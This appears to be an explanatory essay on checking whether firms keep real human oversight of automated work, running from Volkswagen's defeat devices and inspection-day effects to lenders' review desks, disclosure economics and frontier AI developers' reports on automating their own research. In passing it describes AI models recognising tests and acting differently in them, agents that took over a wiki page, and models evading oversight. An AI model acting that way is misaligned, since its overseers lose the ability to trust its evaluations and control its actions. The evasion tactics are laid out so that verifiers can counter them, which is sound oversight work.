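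Under American emissions law, manufacturers applying for approval must declare devices that alter emissions controls. The EPA considered Volkswagen's switches illegal because the company had neither described nor justified them (*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, 2020). A similar rule could require a lender to declare every condition under which an application skips human review, so that an undeclared condition would be a breach whatever the reason for it.

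### Did testing on real roads work?

After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers claimed a legal exemption, for instance to protect the engine, so these results do not prove that they all used a device like Volkswagen's.

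The European Union was already preparing a road test before the scandal. A study of 15 diesel cars by the ICCT (2014) got most of its European data from members of the working group drafting the rules. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a real-driving emissions test, in which portable equipment measures the exhaust on public roads.

The law allows higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory, partly because portable equipment is less accurate. A conformity factor sets the allowance:

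road limit = laboratory limit × conformity factor

The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The first factor was 2.1, so a car could emit 168 milligrams on the road. The EU later cut the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.10, which brings the road limit down to 88 milligrams.

The road-test rules seem to have worked. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that diesel cars approved under the first road-test rules emitted about three-quarters less NOx in its tests than cars approved under the previous standard. Manufacturers had also improved their engines by then, but they had much less reason to install better equipment when they only had to pass a laboratory test.

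Manufacturers could still cheat on the road test. A trip counts only if its speed and acceleration meet published conditions, and a car might recognise the test equipment by its weight or its connection to the diagnostic port. Researchers have therefore tried varying the test. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a driver followed a modified version of the old European profile, staying within 14 km/h of the original speed. The car's NOx emissions rose from about 180 to 584 milligrams per kilometre. Such a small change in driving should not more than triple a car's emissions, so the jump is suspicious even to a tester who cannot inspect the software.

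Another remedy is to let more people run the test. *RTLola on Board* (2021) presents a phone app that lets owners check their car's emissions during ordinary trips and pool the data. A manufacturer would have trouble recognising tests that thousands of customers might be running at any time.

Checks on cars already in use also matter. According to a comparison by the ICCT (2015), American regulators at the time tested such cars both at random and on suspicion, while only some EU countries ran their own checks, which had no legal consequences. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to run its own tests on cars on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

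### Cities and hospitals on inspection days

Behaviour can change under observation without software or a conspiracy. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) examined American air-quality monitors that take a sample only once every six days, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance. Using satellite measurements, which also cover the other days, Zou found pollution about 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The gap was larger when an area risked breaking the legal limit. Cities were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to time the reductions.

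The average gap is small but in the direction one would expect from cheating, and no one could have detected it using the monitors alone.

Surprise inspections do not completely solve this problem. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied older patients at 1,984 hospitals, where inspectors arrive without warning and usually stay about a week. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the three weeks before or after. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93 percent for inspection weeks and 6.41 percent for the surrounding weeks.

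Hospital staff probably concentrated harder while inspectors were in the building, though the study could not show what they did differently. Nobody thinks they deliberately let patients die in other weeks. A difference between a lender's inspection week and its other weeks is likewise not proof of deceit, but it does mean that the inspection week overstates how well the lender normally reviews its loans.

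### How a lender could recognise an inspection

The lenders' 20 reviewers can properly review 2,400 of 10,000 applications a day. A lender that wanted to look better, or to keep fewer reviewers, could watch for several signs:

| Sign of an inspection | How the lender could respond | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| An announced date | Hire temporary reviewers for the week | Random dates |
| Inspectors at reception | Tell reviewers at home to log in | Log entries that the regulator received before it arrived |
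| Visits only during office hours | Let the model decide alone at night | Checks at random hours |
| Test applicants with no history at the lender | Send new customers to reviewers and let the model decide on the rest | Applications from existing customers who agree to help |
| Inspectors who always sample large loans | Review only large loans | A random sample of all decisions |

The trick with new customers is the closest to Volkswagen's. The lender treats every application as a possible test unless it can rule that out, and it can rule out long-standing customers because a regulator's invented applicants could hardly have held an account there for five years. If 76 percent of applicants are long-standing customers, the reviewers have enough time to check the rest properly. They could then catch every planted error in the invented applications while the model alone decided about three-quarters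 of the real ones.

Random dates work well against a lender that cannot react quickly. Suppose it staffs its desk with reviewers on only half of all days. Five checks on random days have a 97 percent chance of including at least one day without reviewers (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). But if reviewers can log in from home within ten minutes, the lender can hide their absence by keeping inspectors waiting at reception for that long. Inspectors should therefore start by examining what happened in the hours before they arrived.

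With records from ordinary operation, the regulator can copy the hospital study's method and compare review times and refusal rates during the inspection with those from the three weeks before and the three weeks after. If reviewers overrule 3 percent of recommendations during the inspection and 0.2 percent in the other weeks, the lender would need to explain the difference. The comparison requires a log that the lender cannot rewrite after the visit and inspectors independent enough to report what they find.

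Access to code would help too. A regulator could search the software that assigns cases for rules that mention inspection dates, the regulator's internet addresses or the age of a customer's account. CurveDiff could find such code in cars because the test profiles were public and the researchers knew which curves to look for. A lender could avoid writing an explicit rule by training a model to send "unusual" applications to people, and that model might learn to pick out the regulator's tests. AI models can also recognise tests themselves and behave differently in them, and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares this behaviour directly with that of the cars. Searching the code would not help if a manager phones the reviewers and asks them to come in on the day of an inspection.

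### Exhaust has a physical measure, attention does not

West Virginia University could measure a Passat's NOx in grams per kilometre on the bench and on the road, then compare both results with the legal limit. No portable instrument measures how much attention a reviewer pays to a loan. Review time, refusals and the share of planted errors she catches are indirect measures, and she can do well on some of them without paying attention.

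The university also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can buy or rent a Passat and drive it to Seattle. An outsider can apply for a loan but can't examine the review desk without the lender's permission, so the lender keeps control over much of the evidence that a car maker gives up when it sells a car.

A regulator can partly avoid the problem of measuring attention by looking for changes in the indirect measures. If review times drop from three minutes to ten seconds the day after every inspection, the regulator can be fairly sure that oversight has changed, even if it can't tell how much attention staff gave each loan in three minutes. This would not catch a lender whose staff rubber-stamp loans all year, including during inspections.

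## Whether firms would reveal their level of human oversight unasked

An outsider needs a lender's permission to examine its review desk, but a lender with a good desk might want to show it. Economists have a well-known argument that nearly every other lender would then have to disclose too, because customers would assume the worst of any that kept quiet. If the argument held for human oversight, the two lenders would have little need for inspectors, since each could take the other's silence as a sign of weak oversight.

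### The unraveling argument

In 1978, Kip Viscusi made an early version of the argument about markets in which sellers can certify their quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more general version in 1981. Economists call the process unraveling.

Suppose the share of loans that staff properly review is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across many lenders. Each lender can prove its share at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. Customers value human review, so every lender wants them to believe that its share is high. Customers assume that a silent lender's share is the average among silent lenders.

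If nobody discloses, customers credit every lender with 0.5. Those above 0.5 gain by publishing their figures, which lowers the average of those that remain silent, and the next group then gains by publishing too:

| Lenders still silent | What customers assume about them | Who discloses next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Lenders above 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | Lenders from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | Lenders from 0.125 to 0.25 |

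Disclosure continues in rounds until the only lenders with no reason to disclose are those that review no applications. The lender described earlier, whose 20 reviewers can handle 24 percent of applications, would disclose in the third round.

### When proof is costly or missing

Proof is rarely free. A lender has to pay an auditor, and it also shows its competitors how it works. Let c be the total cost, measured on the same scale as the review share. If every lender below some level t stays silent, the silent ones average t/2. A lender exactly at t is indifferent between paying for proof and keeping quiet, so

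t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

With c = 0.1, the lowest 20 percent of lenders stay silent, and customers correctly assume that these lenders review 10 percent of their loans on average. The lender with 20 reviewers would still disclose. If it dismissed four of them, the share of loans it reviews would fall to 19.2 percent, and it would do better to stop disclosing. Once c reaches 0.5, no lender gains by disclosing.

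Ronald Dye (1985) identified another obstacle, which is that some firms have no evidence to show. A lender may never have measured how many loans its staff review, and customers can't distinguish it from one that has measured and disliked the result. Let λ be the share of lenders without evidence. They average 0.5. The silent lenders that do have evidence lie below t and average t/2. A lender with evidence is indifferent at t if customers credit silent lenders with exactly t:

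t = [λ/2 + (1−λ)t²/2] / [λ + (1−λ)t]

This rearranges to (1−λ)t² + 2λt − λ = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √λ / (1 + √λ)

If a quarter of lenders have no evidence of their level of human oversight, the others hide any level below one third. Half of all lenders then stay silent, and half of those are hiding a low level. The lender at 24 percent would stay silent and be assumed to have 33 percent. Even if only one lender in a hundred lacked evidence, the others could hide any level below about 9 percent.

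A regulator could weaken this excuse by requiring every lender to measure its review share, without requiring any of them to publish it. If everyone knew about the requirement, λ would be close to zero.

### Senders and receivers in the laboratory

Both formulas assume that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game with cash payments. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or send a blank message, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat a blank message as a 1.

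Senders disclosed high numbers but withheld low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about blank messages, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, so they seem to have withheld low numbers because doing so benefited them.

This can be added to the lenders' model. Suppose a share n of customers naively credit a silent lender with 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. With free proof, the indifferent lender is at

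t = n/2 + (1−n)t/2, which gives t = n/(1+n)

If a third of customers are naive, lenders hide anything below 25 percent, which is just enough to cover the lender at 24.

Feedback would probably be scarce outside the laboratory, because borrowers seldom find out whether anyone read their applications. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers interpret a firm's silence. A rival lender should need less help, since it knows the business and has good reason to be suspicious.

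### Grade cards in restaurant windows

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County provide a test in a real market. County inspectors were already grading restaurants before 1998, when the county introduced cards showing an A, B or C for display in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose, and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue increased by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

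If unraveling had already worked, clean restaurants would have advertised their results and the cards should have changed little. But the cards also made results easier to compare, so restaurants may have stayed silent earlier partly because they lacked a simple, credible format. Scores also rose in cities where displaying the cards was voluntary, which suggests that unraveling can work once such a format exists.

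The best-known result, Jin and Leslie's estimate that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent, is much less secure. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that better data did not support it. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and neighbouring counties without a new grading system saw similar declines afterwards.

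The cards also relied on about 75,000 inspections in 2003, most of them unannounced. The county was in effect paying c for the restaurants. Lenders have no equivalent of a kitchen inspector, so a lender that wanted to disclose its review share voluntarily would first have to persuade somebody credible to check it.

Leslie warned that the restaurant result would not apply everywhere. In an account by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he gave the example of health insurers. Some of their customers want low cost and others want high-quality care at any price, so one grade would not mean the same to everyone. Restaurant customers all prefer a clean kitchen, but people disagree about automation, and a lender may depend on both its supporters and its critics.

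### Investors who reward automation

Two American cases involve companies accused of hiding human work rather than automation. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with Presto Automation over misleading statements about Presto Voice, its system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had told investors that the product eliminated human order-taking. According to Cooley PubCo (2025), the SEC found that people had entered every order in the first version of Presto's own technology, and about 70 percent of orders in a later version during the second half of 2023.

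Presto reported that about 95 percent of orders needed no intervention, but according to the SEC order, that rate counted only intervention by restaurant staff. Workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of orders. Gizmodo noticed that within four months of 2023, the company went from describing orders as taken "without any human intervention" to "without any restaurant staff intervention". The second phrase was more accurate, but a hurried reader would probably have understood it the same way.

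The other company, Nate, ran a shopping app that promised to complete purchases automatically. In April 2025 the Justice Department charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors. According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre secretly made the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". The Information, a technology news site, had described the hidden labour in 2022.

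Nate allegedly had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. According to the indictment, Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and called it a trade secret. In Dye's terms, Nate had the evidence and hid it. An investor who heard the trade secret claim could not tell whether it protected a valuable method or hid an embarrassing number. An investor who insisted on seeing the dashboard before investing would have learned more than one who asked how the technology worked.

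False claims like these could also damage an agreement between the two lenders. If one exaggerates its automation to impress investors, the other may believe the claim and dismiss its own reviewers, even though neither had broken its promise.

### Customers who distrust automation

Other audiences penalise companies that admit to using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary and however they worded it. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people (Schilke and Reimann, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*). Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that he had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20 percent less (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use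 can backfire, research shows*).

Investors also trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use. The same investors might well welcome software that cut a firm's wage bill, so what even one audience wants can depend on the setting.

These experiments measured trust in people and firms that used AI for particular tasks. They did not vary how many loans a lender's staff review, and real customers may care more about the interest rate. The effect may also depend on the form of disclosure. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which examined labels on news articles, found that not all AI disclosures reduce readers' trust. Still, as in the laboratory game, audiences that heard nothing about AI did not assume the worst, so people and firms that used it kept more trust by staying silent than by disclosing it.

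Staying silent is risky, however, because being exposed later reduces trust even more than disclosing does, according to the University of Arizona's account of the research. If exposure reduced trust in a lender one and a half times as much as disclosure, the lender would expect to lose less trust by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below two thirds. That chance is probably far lower for a lender whose records nobody inspects.

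### Why opposite audiences can stop the unraveling

Suppose half of all lenders care mainly about customers, who want human review, and half mainly about investors, who want automation. Outsiders can't tell which are which. Proof is free and everyone has it. Let s be the average review share of silent lenders. The customer-minded lenders below s keep quiet, and so do the investor-minded lenders above s. The average of this mixed group is

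s = [s²/2 + (1−s²)/2] / [s + (1−s)] = 1/2

Half the lenders don't disclose their level of human oversight, and on average they review the same number of loans as the industry as a whole. An outsider therefore learns nothing from their silence about their average level of oversight, even though proof costs nothing and nobody is naive.

A rival can better estimate what share of its loans a silent lender reviews if it knows whether that lender depends on customers or investors. In this example, silent lenders that depend on customers review 25 percent of their loans on average, while those that depend on investors review 75 percent.

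Firms can also avoid the choice by telling each audience something different. In early 2024 the chief executive of UPS said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make its largest layoffs possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune (2024). A lender might similarly tell investors that it processes 95 percent of applications automatically and tell customers that people are involved in every loan. Both statements could be true if "involved" included writing the lending policy. A verifier should ask for one figure with one definition, then look for it in both the investor report and the customer website.

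### New York's empty checkbox

In March 2025 New York added a question about automation to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts, and must then name the technology, according to the National Law Review. Two months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had identified employers' reluctance to admit that automation contributed to layoffs as an obstacle to the policy.

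Nearly a year later, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, and none cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. The state labour department confirmed that no employer had attributed layoffs to technology or automation. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reported that Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among the companies that filed. The latest report, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (3 December 2026), still gave a count of zero, but only for the first year.

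Some of those employers may have been telling the truth. Very few firms in the New York region reported layoffs caused by AI in 2025, according to surveys described in Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In the 2026 survey, 4 percent of service firms that used AI reported them, according to TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended*. If each of New York's 162 employers had a 4 percent chance of having such layoffs, and all reported honestly, the chance that none would report any is about 0.1 percent (0.96¹⁶²). At 1 percent, it is about 20 percent. The surveys are only a rough guide because they include many firms that had no mass layoffs, but they make the count of zero less implausible.

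Employers are more forthcoming elsewhere. Giella cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes Oracle's annual report, in which the company told investors that deploying AI had led to workforce reductions. Investors may take such a statement as a sign of efficiency, whereas ticking the box in New York brings an employer bad publicity and no obvious benefit.

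A simpler fault of the form is that an unticked box can mean "no", "we don't know" or "we skipped this question". Requiring a named executive to answer yes or no would replace the blank with a statement that somebody could later prove false.

California's new law also puts the burden on employers that admit automation. If automation caused a substantial part of a layoff, the employer will have to write "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the layoff notice and list the job functions concerned, according to the National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026). The article gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, though Giella gives July.

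A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 comes closer to what the lenders need. It would require companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, to report each year which tasks AI performs and any human oversight of it, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Companies that failed to report could face penalties of up to $500 a day. The governor had not signed the bill by late August, when its sponsors urged her to sign it in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The state would publish only aggregates by sector, region and business size, so neither lender could look up the other's report.

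### When silence is informative

If a lender has never published its review share, its rival can infer little from that. The lender may not have measured the share, may consider an audit too expensive, or may worry more about its investors than its customers. The same applies to AI developers that publish no figures on how much of their research they have automated.

Silence is much more informative if it follows regular disclosure. In its transparency report for 2014, the online forum Reddit said that it had never received a national security letter, a secret government demand for user data. Reddit left that statement out of the next year's report. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way, and many readers concluded that a letter had arrived. Reddit had shown that it could easily make the statement, so the usual innocent explanations for silence were weak.

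The two lenders could create the same conditions by agreeing to each publish an audited review share every month, using the same definition and the same minimum review time. Investors and customers would then see the same number. If one lender stopped publishing, the other could reasonably treat the missing month as a warning sign, after allowing a few days for an auditor's delay. This check would not detect a lender that kept publishing a false number.

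## What frontier AI developers report about the automation of their own research

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how far it had automated its own research. Its rival Anthropic did the same on 17 September. No law required either company to publish. As Anthropic had argued in June, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. These two developers are probably the closest real counterpart to the lenders, but they had not agreed on a definition before publishing.

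### Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5

Both companies drew on *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI took the idea from O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. O\*NET describes computer research too vaguely to be much use, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. It sorted them into six groups (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and rated how far AI had automated each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these ratings automation levels (AL).

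| Level | Name | Who does what | A lender's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | An employee reads the application alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups or wording | She asks a chatbot what a term means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person reviews everything | Software summarises the file and she decides |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person still makes the calls | The model drafts an assessment, and she questions it and decides |
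| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | The model decides and she approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement | The model's answer goes straight to the applicant |

A rival would care most about the distinction between AL4 and AL5. If the employee approves loans without reading them, the work is at AL5, but the lender would probably still get an AL4 rating because its records would contain her approvals.

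Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the task list a first attempt. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list based on today's jobs would miss such progress.

### Anthropic's index

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude, the company's own model, produced most of the ratings. In August, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

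A model that rates its own contribution could overstate or understate it. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true AL4 share would be about 19 percent. But the same error rate would also have inflated February's figure, which was below 1 percent, so most of the rise is probably real unless Anthropic changed the rating model or had very little work at AL3 in February. An outsider could check for such errors by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

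Agents also create records automatically, while conversations between researchers often go unrecorded, so the index could understate human involvement in the decisions that people talk through.

Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A second automated system examines the work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

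Engineers at Anthropic also supervise the agents they start, so human oversight there extends beyond those 50 transcripts. To calculate a bound on review time, a verifier would need to know how many people do this. If 3,000 people did, each working 40 of the week's 168 hours, an average of 714 would be at work at any moment, each supervising 42 agents.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents run. In mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

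An agent that runs nonstop completes three eight-hour workdays every 24 hours. A ratio of about 3 could therefore describe a researcher who watches three agents during an eight-hour day, or one who runs a single agent around the clock and is absent for two-thirds of its work. OpenAI reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once, but this doesn't show how closely they watch them.

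OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. An intervention is some evidence that a person was paying attention. However, the figure covers only successes, so it presumably leaves out tasks that researchers stopped because the agent was doing something dangerous. When nobody intervened, the researcher may have checked the result line by line at the end or used it unread.

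According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This is weak support for the claim, because a decision to start an enormous training run takes far fewer words than the code for it.

### Why a reader cannot convert one figure into the other

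Anthropic used the scale from Epoch AI's proposal, and OpenAI used the other half of the proposal, six groups of tasks, to sort its agents' output. One company reported a share of work, and the other reported a ratio of hours.

Suppose agents at one laboratory complete 26 of every 100 tasks from a short request, and each task takes an agent 20 minutes. At a second laboratory, agents never lead a task, but each researcher has an agent that monitors her experiments around the clock and alerts her to faults. The second laboratory would report three agent-workdays for each human workday and no tasks at AL4. It would look far more automated than the first on OpenAI's measure and far less automated on Anthropic's.

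A developer could also change any of these figures without changing how it works:

| Figure | To make it lower | To make it higher | What a verifier should demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work at AL4 | Split human-led work into smaller tasks | Switch to a more generous rating model | One task list and one rating model, applied to old records too |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Count more staff as researchers | Leave idle agents running | Total agent hours and staff hours, with a list of the job types included |
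| Share of tasks with an intervention | Stop counting answers to an agent's questions | Count every message as an intervention | A fixed definition and a random sample of transcripts |

If a company had 26 tasks at AL4 and 74 below it, splitting each of the 74 in two would cut its AL4 share from 26 to 15 percent. If OpenAI counted 50 percent more staff as researchers, and the extra staff used no agents, its ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 2.1. OpenAI already defines a researcher broadly, as any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

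A rival can't simply correct for the bias, because developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their automation. Chan and colleagues expect that some may understate it for fear of government intervention. But OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about the value businesses get from its products, where a high number helps advertise them.

A developer that publishes detailed statistics may still not disclose other matters. Fortune (2026) reported that shortly before OpenAI published its figures, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

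### Measures that come closer to human oversight

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of research automation in March 2026, six months before these disclosures. The following five could tell a rival the most about whether people still direct the work:

| Measure | What the company would record | Main weakness, according to Chan and colleagues | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's role in decisions such as launching a training run | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations | High |
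| Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity, including review of AI output | Time is a poor guide to quality, and software can't see mental effort | Low to moderate |
| Permission lists | Actions AI may take at each level of human approval | Practice may differ from the rules, and approval may be perfunctory | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing | Computing used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Companies may sort the same activity differently, and demand from customers also changes the shares | High |
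| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Price changes, larger training runs or waste can also raise it | Moderate |

The survey on high-stakes decisions comes closest to what the lenders need. Staff would complete it for each such decision, perhaps as part of the sign-off for a training run. They would mark whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. They would also describe the oversight they exercised. A manager could make her reliance on AI look smaller by rewriting one paragraph of each recommendation before accepting it.

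Tracking researchers' time reveals less to competitors, but employees may object to software that classifies everything on their screens. The software could also record an open window as a review. A permission list is easier to compile because a company that uses agents must already decide what they may do. But the company could satisfy a verifier by requiring approval for every important action, then grant exceptions freely. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record notable exceptions. These records would help if the verifier could compare them with the settings on the company's systems.

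A company could disguise growing use of agents by labelling their computing as "evaluation" or "experiments". It could also report figures from a period that suits it. Anthropic reported that in one sample week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of its research computing and about 12 percent of the computing for AI-driven research. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing. A verifier should choose the sample week so that the company cannot pick a favourable one.

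Capital share is the easiest to calculate:

capital share = research computing costs / total research spending × 100

If a developer spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, computing makes up 80 percent of its spending. If computing prices then rise by a quarter, that share rises to 83 percent even though everyone works as before. The developer could also raise the share by replacing its own data-centre technicians with a cloud contract, because it would then count the cost of that labour as computing.

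A more serious limitation of all these measures is that they may barely change when a company automates its most important research decisions. Suppose people keep only 2 of every 100 research tasks, including deciding which experiments to run. If the company automates those too, an index of automated tasks rises by just two points, although no person is directing the research any more. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that if one human activity still limits the speed of research, automating it could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing these measures. Rivals should therefore ask about a few specific decisions, such as who may launch a large training run, and give less weight to averages over thousands of tasks.

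### What METR found in Anthropic's February report

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of its own staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in a review published in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

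METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated replies to such questions are hard to get. Sample size matters even if everyone gives the same answer. If 16 employees reply and none believes that a model can replace a junior researcher, as many as 17 percent of all staff could still believe it, at 95 percent confidence.

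Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This mistake may have had little effect on the result, but New York's unticked automation box is hard to interpret because of the same confusion between a missing answer and a "no".

METR's other main criticism was that the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR repeated this criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic addressed acceleration in its next report, in August. It wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

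METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based mostly on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A correct conclusion can therefore rest on poor evidence, and a rival that trusted Anthropic's next conclusion because this one was right could be misled. METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer choices and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

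The review also depended on Anthropic's willingness to give METR unpublished material. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company now plans to go further by embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

### Measuring the pace of development

Rivals that can't verify who does the research could instead monitor how fast it advances. OpenAI has proposed publishing pretraining perplexity for this purpose. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gives to the N tokens that actually appear, then

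perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A sudden fall in perplexity from one model to the next would suggest rapid progress, whether people or agents were responsible.

Perplexity figures are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and splits it into tokens the same way. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a passage of 1,000 tokens. If its developer splits the passage into 1,250 shorter tokens and the model gives the whole passage the same probability, the perplexity drops to 6.3. A developer that wanted to appear slow could report an older model's perplexity. Perplexity would also not reflect most progress from later training stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

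Slowing work on one model may not slow the company. In August, OpenAI imposed stricter security on its unreleased Astra model. Its data show that the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A rival that monitored only Astra would have seen something close to a pause. An agreement to slow down would therefore need to cover all of a company's computing and how the company uses it.

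### Public reports, confidential reports and competition law

OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other developers to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for regulation in September, but President Trump rejected new rules, Ghaffary reported.

Some existing laws require developers to disclose related information, though none of the provisions described here requires them to report an automation level. The EU AI Act requires certain developers to disclose some information about computing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency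 services office, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Public reporting gives rivals the most information but encourages companies to choose measures that won't harm them. The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend would include AI use in high-stakes decisions, computing and capital share. In a small industry, even published aggregate figures can reveal an individual company's figures. If a regulator published the average of two developers' AL4 shares as 40 percent, the developer at 26 percent could work out that the other was at 54 percent. With three developers, it could work out only the average of the other two.

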